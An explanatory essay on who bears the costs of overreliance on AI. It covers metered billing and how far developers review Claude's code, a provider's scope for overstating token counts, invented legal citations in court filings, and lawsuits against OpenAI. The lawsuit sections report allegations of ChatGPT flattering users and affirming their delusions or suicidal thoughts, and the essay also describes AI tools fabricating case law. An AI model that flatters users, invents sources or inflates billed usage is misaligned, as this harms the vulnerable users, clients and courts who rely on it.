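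Anthropic can also get from the first row to the second without making the developer less careful. If Claude made smaller changes, explained them better and showed which tests it had run, she might be able to review its work equally well in five minutes instead of 25. Anthropic's daily revenue from her would then triple. Metered billing therefore gives a company a stronger reason to make human review quicker than selling adverts or flat subscriptions does. But a developer who skims for five minutes produces the same revenue as one who reviews well in five minutes.

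Skipping the review can also be sensible for the customer. Suppose one fix in ten contains a mistake, and a 25-minute review always finds it but costs $33 of her time. The review is worth doing if a mistake would cost the company more than $333. If a second model has already caught half of the mistakes, only one fix in 20 still contains one. The threshold then rises to $667, so a company that buys a good automated check is right to read less code.

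Relying on an automated check goes wrong if the check is worse than the company thinks. Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots applies here, since a model may well miss mistakes made by another copy of itself. If the second model catches only a tenth of the mistakes, the threshold for review should be $370. A company that believes it catches half will skip reviews wherever a mistake would cost between $370 and $667, and lose money by doing so. These thresholds count only the company's own losses, so when unchecked work can harm other people, the company may skip even more reviews that should be done.

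### Whether engineers are checking less

There is little direct evidence that software engineers have cut back on review. Some of the 119 practitioners in de Souza Santos and colleagues' survey said that they still checked the model's output, but the sample is small, and self-reports are a weak test of how carefully anyone reads, since a developer who skims a change and approves it would probably call that checking. The survey can show that engineers have come to depend on the tools, but not whether more mistakes get past them.

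Franzen reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. Companies have a legal motive to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this doesn't show that reviewers have already fallen behind. The warning is still notable because Anthropic's revenue depends on delegation.

The growth in spending fits that concern. If long-standing customers spend nine times as much as a year ago but have not hired nine times as many reviewers, each reviewer has more AI work to deal with. It is hard to tell how much more, because the agent uses some of the extra tokens to run tests or reread its own code, which should make a reviewer's job easier. It uses others on work that needs no careful review, such as a quick prototype.

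Software companies could find out more easily than most whether their staff rely too much on AI agents. Their systems usually record who approved a change, how long it waited for approval, and whether somebody later had to reverse it. A company could compare AI-written changes from before and after its use of agents increased sharply, matching them by size and by the part of the program they affect. If approvals had become faster and reversals more common, its engineers would probably be relying on the agents too much. Faster approvals without more reversals would suggest that the engineers' trust was justified, although some bugs go unnoticed for years.

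### How a seller could overstate the token count

Metered billing also requires customers to trust the provider's token count. They can count the words in an answer, but the number of tokens depends on how the model divided the text, which only the provider sees. This is a hidden-action problem, in which one party can profit at the other's expense by doing something the other can't observe. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for models sold by the token.

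In their example, a user asks for the oldest city in the world and the model answers "Damascus", which it writes as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. Let *r* be the price of a token, *c* the cost of generating one, *k* the number of tokens the model generated and *k′* the number the provider reports. The provider earns

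*rk′* − *ck*.

Reporting an extra token raises *k′* but not *k*, so the entire extra charge is profit. The overcharge is tiny for any one customer. At the Opus price, two false tokens cost $0.00004, and overstating all the output in the hypothetical bug fix by 10% would add eight cents to the bill. But a provider that did this across billions of dollars of sales would make a lot of money.

One possible safeguard is an audit in which the provider must disclose the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token as it wrote. A customer could then see that "Da" was a very unlikely first token. If the provider also stops its model from choosing very unlikely tokens, as many do, the reported split would be implausible and the customer would have grounds to contest it.

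Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that under these rules a cheating provider can't expect to find the longest plausible split efficiently. But their shortcut algorithm finds splits that are longer than the original and still look plausible. In tests on open models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, it brought in more extra revenue than it cost to run. So disclosure makes cheating harder but not unprofitable. Providers may also refuse to disclose the probabilities, because rivals could use them to learn how the model works.

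Artola Velasco and colleagues favour charging by the character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it, so reporting a false split earns nothing extra. They show that if every character has the same price, only per-character pricing removes the incentive to misreport. A provider whose tokens average four characters could switch from $20 per million tokens to $5 per million characters and take in about the same overall. It would make more profit on long tokens than on short ones, because both cost the same to generate.

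All this shows that companies have an incentive to misreport tokens and a way to do it. It is not evidence that Anthropic or any other company has done so, and a company caught misreporting would risk losing customers who can leave at short notice.

Charging by the character wouldn't stop a provider from selling longer answers or agents that take more steps, and the sums are much larger for a coding agent. If the hypothetical bug needed only 12 calls, the bill should have been $1.63 instead of $4.00. The developer can't easily tell whether the other eight calls were necessary, because they could have come from a careful agent rerunning the tests or from a clumsy one. A company can collect the extra money without cheating, simply by not making its agent more efficient.

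Artola Velasco and colleagues cite a method by Sun and colleagues for detecting tokens that a provider has added to a model's hidden reasoning. They also cite a proposal by Saig and colleagues to pay providers for performance, which is meant to stop them from secretly using a cheaper model. Paying for each bug fixed would also remove the provider's gain from unnecessary steps, but someone other than the provider should then check whether the agent really fixed the bug.

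### Buyers who read their invoices

A company that spends millions on Claude is harder to exploit than the woman with the cold remedy. It sees what it spends, often has staff to reduce that spending, and can try the same task on a rival's model. More than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million with Anthropic in the year to September.

Some customers objected to the cost in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a critic who thought some open-source models were as good "without the price tag". The article says Anthropic is more exposed than other AI companies because it depends so heavily on businesses. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations had already pulled back because of consumption costs. It advises companies to resist long-term contracts and work out where rising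 use could increase their bills.

Anthropic estimates that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. For revenue to stay level after such a cut, customers have to send 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as many tasks. A company might make this cut if it expected cheaper work to attract many more tasks, but not if it only wanted to increase the usage it billed for. So far, total revenue has kept growing despite the lower prices. It rose by 47% in the third quarter, although this was well below the 144% of the quarter before.

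Cost may not be the main reason for the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly in quality with those of OpenAI and others, and mentions claims that customers use less in the summer. If he is right about quality, it is encouraging that business buyers notice when a rival's model works better and move their spending. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. Because such customers can switch easily, a seller can't let its agent produce obviously bad code for long.

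Buyers notice high prices and obvious failures much more readily than they notice that their own staff have stopped reading the AI's work. In the invented bug fix, Claude costs $4 and the careful human review costs $33, so a manager can save far more by cutting the review than by bargaining over token prices. Pressure on costs could therefore lead to less checking, even while it keeps Anthropic's prices down. A company that tracks defects would eventually notice mistakes that cause visible failures, but its figures would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet.

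Anthropic also has some freedom to put customers' judgement ahead of sales. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. That would let it advise a customer to review more and delegate less, but the duty does not require this in any particular case, and its spending commitments give it a reason to encourage more usage.

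The customer has the most direct control over how AI work is checked. Its developers decide how closely to read each change, but they don't pay the invoice and seldom bear the full consequences of a failure, so the customer has reason to set rules for them. It can require a second person to approve any change to important code, whatever the agent or a reviewing model reports. Anthropic can't remove such a rule, but a heavy workload can make it less effective. A reviewer who has to approve 96 changes in an eight-hour day has at most five minutes for each.

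## Invented legal citations and the costs that fall on other people

When a company stops reading the code its AI agents write, it has to deal with most of the resulting bugs itself. A lawyer who files a brief without checking it immediately makes work for other people, because the judge and opposing lawyers have to look up the cases it cites. If an AI invented some of those cases, the judge may write a public order explaining who relied on what, how much time other people wasted and who must pay. Few other kinds of overreliance leave such a detailed record of the harm they cause.

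The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent court decisions. According to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, they stood by the cases when the court challenged them and submitted ChatGPT-written copies of the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. At the time, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would stop other professionals from making similar mistakes. He later called this assumption naive in a blog post about the database, which Charlotin had started in spring 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

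### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His database covers decisions from dozens of countries in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fakes that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so it can't show how often the problem occurs.

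Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026. Many record only a warning. The database lists a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 and a sum of money in 158, with a median of $3,000.

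The numbers now seem to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The recent figures will probably rise, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, so at least 33 of those came from earlier quarters. British figures, by contrast, suggest an increase. Lee's tracker listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases in early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

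Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases, which seems fair given how many documents courts receive. The database is more useful for finding out who bears the consequences when something goes wrong.

### A ledger for one brief

*Lacey v. State Farm* is a dispute between a policyholder and her insurer. In April 2025, her lawyers filed a ten-page brief arguing that State Farm should hand over certain documents. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The federal court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to handle the document dispute. His order gives enough figures to tally the costs.

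| Who | What they lost or paid | What they got back |
|---|---|---|
| The two law firms | $31,100 | Nothing |
| Their client | The chance to get the documents through this motion | Nothing |
| State Farm | Nearly $25,000 in lawyers' fees and $26,100 for the special master's time | $31,100 |
| The special master | Time spent on invented law, which he nearly put in an order | Fees of about $26,100, which the law firms had to cover |
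| The companies that sold the AI tools | Nothing | – |

The law firms paid 61% of the roughly $51,100 in recorded costs, and State Farm paid the rest, nearly $20,000. That figure overstates the harm to State Farm, because both sides filed their briefs at the same time and State Farm would have written its own anyway. Wilner was trying to deter others, and he thought $5,000 towards State Farm's legal fees was enough to do that. A court that wanted to compensate State Farm fully would have had to work out how much of its $25,000 in legal fees the fake citations had caused.

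The client's loss has no dollar figure, though it could be the largest cost. Wilner wrote that she was clearly not at fault but would bear the outcome of her lawyers' actions. Her loss could far exceed $31,100 if the documents would have helped her win, but she lost very little if State Farm was entitled to keep them private.

The lawyer who introduced the invented citations had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, according to the ABA Journal. The first two are research tools sold to lawyers. Wilner did not identify which tool had produced the fake cases or consider whether its seller should pay. In the worked example at the start, a company would stop encouraging reliance only if it bore at least 62.5% of the expected harm. In this case the sellers bore none of it, unless the lawyers cancelled their subscriptions afterwards.

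### How the errors got past two law firms

This lawyer said in a sworn statement that he had read the California bar's guidance on AI beforehand and knew he had a duty to check his sources. He used the tools to outline the brief and sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them that AI had helped write it. They put the material into the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations.

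K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using legal AI tools until they had been trained. This safeguard didn't help, because the AI-generated text came in an email from a colleague they trusted. One partner explained that he had not doubted the citations because he had worked with the sender for years. He may well have had no particular confidence in AI. A warning on a chatbot's screen doesn't reach people who get the text from someone else.

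The firms also had a chance to correct their errors. When Wilner couldn't find two of the cases, he emailed the lawyers to ask about them. Later that day, they sent a new version that left out those two citations but still contained about half a dozen other errors. He considered this perhaps the worst part of their conduct, and it is hard to blame on the software.

### What opponents get back

A fine goes to the court, while an award of fees goes to the opponent who had to deal with the fake cases. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) quotes the Oregon State Bar's general counsel, Ankur Doshi, as saying that fabricated citations create extra work for the court and opposing lawyers, which can raise the other side's legal bills.

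Courts in Oregon have gone furthest in setting fines for invented citations. The state's Court of Appeals charges $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for a false quotation. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family quarrel over a winery, a federal judge applied the same amounts to 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, for a fine of $15,500. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* reports that he added $94,704 for the opponents' legal fees, bringing the total to $110,204. He went beyond the set fines because lawyers "weigh risks and rewards for a living", and some might decide that a known fine was worth risking.

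The client in that case had been seeking $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, and the judge permanently dismissed her claims, so on paper she lost more than her lawyers did. She is a less sympathetic figure than the client in *Lacey* because the judge found that she had probably drafted the briefs herself with AI. The plaintiffs have appealed.

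Winning an award doesn't guarantee payment. By June 2026, the main lawyer in *Couvrette* hadn't paid the $15,500 fine. In a New York case, opposing lawyers who had uncovered a lawyer's use of AI tried to collect from him directly, but he gave them the "runaround." A judge then ordered him to pay them nearly $39,000 (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered lawyers to pay the $8,044.25 in fees that the other side incurred responding to fake citations. It imposed no separate fine because it wanted to compensate the opponent and thought the lawyers were unlikely to do it again. Mealey's *Oregon Panel Awards $8,044 In Attorney Fees For Responding To Fake Cites* (2026) notes the court's point that it could order compensation for the lost time but not give it back. Awards like this are still the exception.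 Nearly three-quarters of the American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database record no payment to anybody.

### Outside the courts

In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the country's employment department about the system that penalises welfare claimants who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. After a university researcher spotted the errors, Deloitte published a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

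The department could get some money back because it had a contract with Deloitte, but taxpayers still paid the earlier instalments. The researcher who did the checking had no contract and received no fee. In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a report by KPMG, a rival consultancy, had also been full of AI hallucinations. Readers usually pay nothing for a consultancy's general report on a topic like AI, so they have no fee to reclaim if they act on an invented source.

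These cases became public because somebody complained or a journalist wrote about them. Broader incident records are also limited by their dependence on such reports. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. An incident counted as overreliance only if all three models labeled it as a case of people relying on an AI system without adequate checking or supervision. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, and they remained a substantial share of the total.

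The rise could simply mean that more people were using AI. The steady share suggests that overreliance hasn't faded as people have got used to these systems, but that share depends on which incidents get reported. *Lacey*, for example, is in the AI Incident Database, along with news coverage that mentions the size and reputation of the firms involved. A small business that acts on a bad answer about tax would be much less likely to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the known harms from language models are often isolated cases, and argue that this is partly because researchers lack good ways to measure overreliance.

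### Who is told to check

Developers' terms make users responsible for checking output. In early 2025, OpenAI's terms for individual users required them to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it. The terms also capped OpenAI's liability to a user at $100 or the user's payments over the last 12 months, whichever was greater. For a Plus subscriber paying $20 a month, the cap would be $240, less than 1% of what the law firms paid in *Lacey*. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users were not to rely on Claude's output without confirming it independently.

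A cap like this binds customers because they accepted it. An opponent such as State Farm never accepted it, but to recover its losses from the developer, it would have to sue and show that the developer, rather than the lawyer who filed the brief, was responsible for them.

American courts also put the duty on the lawyer. Under the federal rules, anyone who signs a brief certifies that they have reasonably inquired into the law it relies on. Vaquill quotes the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as saying lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally doesn't matter whether a person or a machine invented the case. The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal technology company supplies the tool.

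The marketing makes stronger claims than the terms. OpenAI promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" on its GPT-5 launch page in August 2025. That month, Turley confirmed that the company still advised people to double-check ChatGPT's answers. The two messages are compatible, since people check experts' work too, but a user who has read only the launch page has less reason to check.

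Some sellers of legal research tools have advertised "hallucination-free" citations. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, found that leading tools of this kind hallucinated 17–33% of the time. Its definition of hallucination included citing real cases that didn't support the point, so the rate of wholly invented cases would be lower. The tools may also have improved since. But a lawyer who believed the adverts had a better excuse for not checking citations than one who used an ordinary chatbot.

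Large companies in general say little publicly about the risks of AI. *Unmitigated?* examined documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, collected mostly in early 2026, and found that 32 of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk at all. It estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. A company counted as acknowledging a risk even if it described no response to it. Five risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, made up more than half of all acknowledgements, and overreliance was not one of them.

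Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed when the researchers drew their sample, so the results are better evidence about the companies that buy AI than about the main companies selling assistants. A company may also manage a risk without publishing anything about it. Still, a client who wants to know whether her bank or consultant checks its AI's work will often find no published information.

### Who can check most cheaply

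There is a good argument for making the lawyer pay for the harm from invented citations. When several people could prevent a harm, it is usually cheapest to make whoever can prevent it most easily pay for it. A lawyer knows which statements in a brief matter, is trained to read cases and charges the client for doing so. The seller of a general chatbot may not know that its answer will end up in court. Lawyers might also check less if sellers had to pay for every invented case.

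Yet lawyers keep filing fake cases after three years of fines and embarrassing headlines. A notice from the Oregon Court of Appeals says that the court has been receiving more of them as AI use has spread. One possible reason is that the fines are too small. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawyer whose time costs $500 an hour needs three minutes to look up a case. The check costs $25. If she worries only about Oregon's $500 fine, the check is worth making when the chance that the case is fake and the court notices is above

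25/500 = 5%.

In the *Lacey* brief, two of the 27 citations, or 7.4%, were to cases that did not exist. At that rate, the fine alone would justify checking only if courts caught about two-thirds of the nonexistent cases. Lawyers also worry about their reputation, their licence and paying the other side's fees, so the actual deterrent is stronger. But it weakens as AI invents fewer cases. If only one citation in 1,000 were fake, the expected fine for leaving a case unchecked would be 50 cents at most. Skipping the check would then look sensible to the lawyer, even though her opponent and client would still bear much of the harm from a fake citation.

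The argument also applies poorly to people who represent themselves, the largest group in the American data. They often use AI because they can't get a lawyer. Many wouldn't know where to look up a case, and a fine does little to teach them. Their opponents may have trouble recovering any money from them.

The seller may be able to check for nonexistent cases at the lowest cost. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers software that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its records and flags those it can't find. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) explains that people can also connect several popular AI assistants to these records, so that the assistant looks cases up instead of guessing. A seller that built such a check into its product would do it once for all its users, including those who had never heard of the problem.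 A failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake, because the records are incomplete, but it is a good reason to look further.

Sellers have some commercial reason to do this, since lawyers would rather pay for a tool that doesn't embarrass them. Charlotin attributes the recent fall in cases mainly to better models and tools. If he is right, competition may have reduced the problem more than fines have, although their effects are hard to separate because lawyers want accurate tools partly to avoid fines.

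Competition on accuracy works less well when buyers can't tell which products failed. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that 466 list the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT is named most often, but it is also very widely used, so this doesn't show that it is less accurate than its rivals. Judges could help by asking lawyers which tool they used and recording the answer. This would take almost no effort and might influence sellers more than another fine on a lawyer.

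A lookup also catches only one kind of mistake. In *Lacey*, it would have found the two nonexistent cases but missed the false quotations attributed to real ones, which somebody had to find by reading the decisions. Hicks describes recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The opponent has no reason to complain about a needless concession, and a judge may not notice a missing argument. Such mistakes can lose the client a case she might have won, and she will probably never connect the loss with the AI.

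## The lawsuits that seek to make OpenAI pay for harm from reliance

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the law firms had to pay for relying on cases invented by AI tools, but the companies that sold the tools did not. The governments and families suing OpenAI, who include nine US states and dozens of private plaintiffs, want the developer to pay. Many of them argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT to win people's trust and did too little to protect those who relied on it. By the start of December 2026, OpenAI had not been found liable in any of these suits, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what ChatGPT did remain allegations.

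### What nine states allege

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits have the same counsel and contain large identical passages.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable in general. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents or friends, according to Open Magazine's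 *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models, a demand that has little to do with reliance. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants rules for the whole industry.

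### How Florida connects reliance with money

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI benefits commercially when people trust ChatGPT and keep talking to it. OpenAI's adverts show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Sam Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida says these adverts don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. According to the complaint, once people trust ChatGPT, its agreeable, human-like manner keeps them talking. Longer conversations then give OpenAI more training data and lead some users to buy more expensive plans.

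The complaint's clearest example of a sale involves Allan Brooks, who never finished high school. He spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had broken modern cryptography. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him he needed a paid plan to develop his theory, and that he upgraded immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their communications and flattered him in 91%. Brooks has filed his own lawsuit against OpenAI in California.

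This is one customer, and a man who talks to ChatGPT for weeks on a flat subscription may cost OpenAI more than he pays. Florida's wider evidence is weaker. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but "yes" is the right answer to many questions. Florida also cites a medical study in which people using AI misdiagnosed themselves about as often as people without it. The study is a good reason to doubt adverts about managing one's health with ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made the average patient worse off.

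Florida describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to draw people into deeper conversations. The company's handling of the April 2025 update looks more like misplaced trust in its metrics, but Florida may not need to prove a deliberate plan. Under the state's consumer protection law, a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Staff warned OpenAI about the update before its release, which could help Florida show that the company should have known.

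Under the same law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The second condition is close to the economist's idea of an internality, since people can't avoid a harm they don't foresee. The third will be harder for Florida to meet. Florida asserts in its complaint that the harms outweigh any benefit of using ChatGPT, but a billion people use it every week, and most of them probably get something worthwhile from it. Florida has a better chance if it attacks particular practices, such as weak age checks, instead of the whole product.

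### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to a summary of his parents' complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT affirmed his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation, helped him write a note, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed.

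In their complaint, Matthew and Maria Raine link these exchanges to OpenAI's design of GPT-4o. They argue that its memory and human-like manner served to maximise engagement and made minors more vulnerable, according to another legal summary, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*. They also say that OpenAI rushed its safety testing and did not adequately warn families about psychological dependency.

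They also allege that OpenAI had an alternative. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the complaint's claim that the company already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI could have stopped the conversations without making ChatGPT less friendly to everyone else.

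The *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for negligence and for strict product liability, each based on both defective design and a failure to warn. To prove negligence, the parents must show that OpenAI was careless. Under strict liability, they can win even if OpenAI took reasonable care, provided the product was defective and the defect caused the harm. One test of a defect is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This test could increase OpenAI's liability for encouraging trust, because the more it advertises ChatGPT as safe and expert, the more safety an ordinary customer will expect.

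OpenAI blames "misuse" and invokes limits on its liability, as Malik reported in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. It has also said that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If so, ChatGPT did respond to the danger, but the figure could also help his parents' case because it suggests that the system repeatedly detected the risk and still continued the conversation.

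His parents' case is now part of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, placed lawsuits from several counties before one court in San Francisco. The cases remain separate, but the court can settle shared legal questions once and the plaintiffs can use the same evidence from OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases discussed in the request for coordination involve deaths and only two involve minors. More plaintiffs have sued since. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held liable.

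### Harm to people who weren't using ChatGPT

In 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had been telling ChatGPT that he suspected her of poisoning him. The Florida Attorney General says ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy and interpreted her annoyance over a printer as a sign that she was protecting a surveillance device.

The deaths led to two lawsuits. The suit for Soelberg's estate concerns harm to the customer, since he was a user. The suit for his mother's estate, now among the coordinated California cases, concerns an externality in the strict sense, because she was not the customer.

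OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the parallel one in California state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, finding that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

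The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI wants the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

The shooting is a weaker example of harm from reliance, even though its victims clearly had no part in the gunman's use of ChatGPT. According to the widow, ChatGPT gave the gunman information he wanted for something he already intended to do. Soelberg, by contrast, allegedly believed something false because ChatGPT confirmed it. A less sycophantic assistant might have helped in Soelberg's case, but preventing the shooting would have depended more on ChatGPT refusing to answer questions or on OpenAI noticing a threat.

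OpenAI can less easily say it couldn't have known about a danger once somebody has warned it. In April 2026, a woman sued the company because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered that the account stay blocked and that the woman's lawyers receive his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order gave her some protection before any ruling on whether OpenAI owed her damages.

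### What liability does to the sums

In the invented example at the start, a company gains $50 per subscriber from a more confident assistant that does $80 of expected harm, and it holds back only if it bears more than 62.5% of that harm. Damages raise its share, but most injured people never sue. If a fraction *p* of the harm leads to a successful claim, and the average award is *m* times the loss, the company refrains when

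*p* × *m* > 0.625.

Suppose one user in 1,000 loses $80,000, and one in ten of these users wins a case. Awards of $80,000 would make the company pay for only a tenth of the losses. To deter the company, awards would have to average more than $500,000, or 6.25 times the loss. This is one argument for punitive damages, which courts can add to compensation when a defendant has behaved especially badly.

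Civil penalties could have the same effect without any injured person suing. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. At the maximum, proving one violation for every 200 subscribers would cancel the invented company's $50 gain. Florida has millions of ChatGPT users, so the theoretical total is very large, but a court would have to decide what counts as one violation and could set a much lower penalty.

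How much the company pays also depends on the type of liability. Suppose that, for $5 per subscriber, it could detect users in distress and halve the expected harm to $40. Under a negligence rule, installing the detector might satisfy the court that the company had been careful, and it would then keep $45 of its gain and pay nothing for the remaining harm. If the court found the assistant defective and applied strict liability, and every injured user recovered in full, the company would also pay the $40 and keep only $5. It would therefore have much more reason to consider making the assistant sound less confident.

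Lawsuits can also affect a company before any verdict. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls the following month. The suit may not have prompted these changes, since OpenAI had already announced other mental health measures that August. Besides damages, the company risks legal fees, bad publicity and the disclosure of internal documents.

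Some changes prompted by these lawsuits might not benefit users. If a warning were enough to defeat a claim, OpenAI's cheapest response would be to add a standard disclaimer to every answer, and people would soon stop reading it. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, Florida's demands include an order against misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. Such an order might lead OpenAI to make more modest claims in its adverts without changing the product.

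### Which obstacles have given way

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida issued the best-known ruling on chatbot liability, in a case that did not involve OpenAI. The judge allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character Technologies, which made Character.ai, and Google to proceed. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024.

Two of the defendants' arguments failed at that stage. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also declined to hold, so early in the case, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not publish the terms. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and this one meant that no jury heard the case and no higher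 court reviewed the ruling. Judges in California don't have to follow the ruling.

| Case | Who suffered the alleged harm | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A young user | Early ruling for the family, then a settlement |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | A young user | Coordinated in California; no finding on liability |
| Suit for Soelberg's estate | A user | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it |
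| Suit for Adams's estate | A user's mother | Coordinated in California; no finding on liability |
| Florida State University suit | A man the gunman killed | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Nine state suits | Consumers and the public | Complaints filed; no finding on liability |

The speech defence is still in dispute. In the university shooting case, the widow has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Caution about liability is reasonable, because a company that had to pay whenever someone acted badly after reading an answer would probably refuse many legitimate questions about medicine, history or crime.

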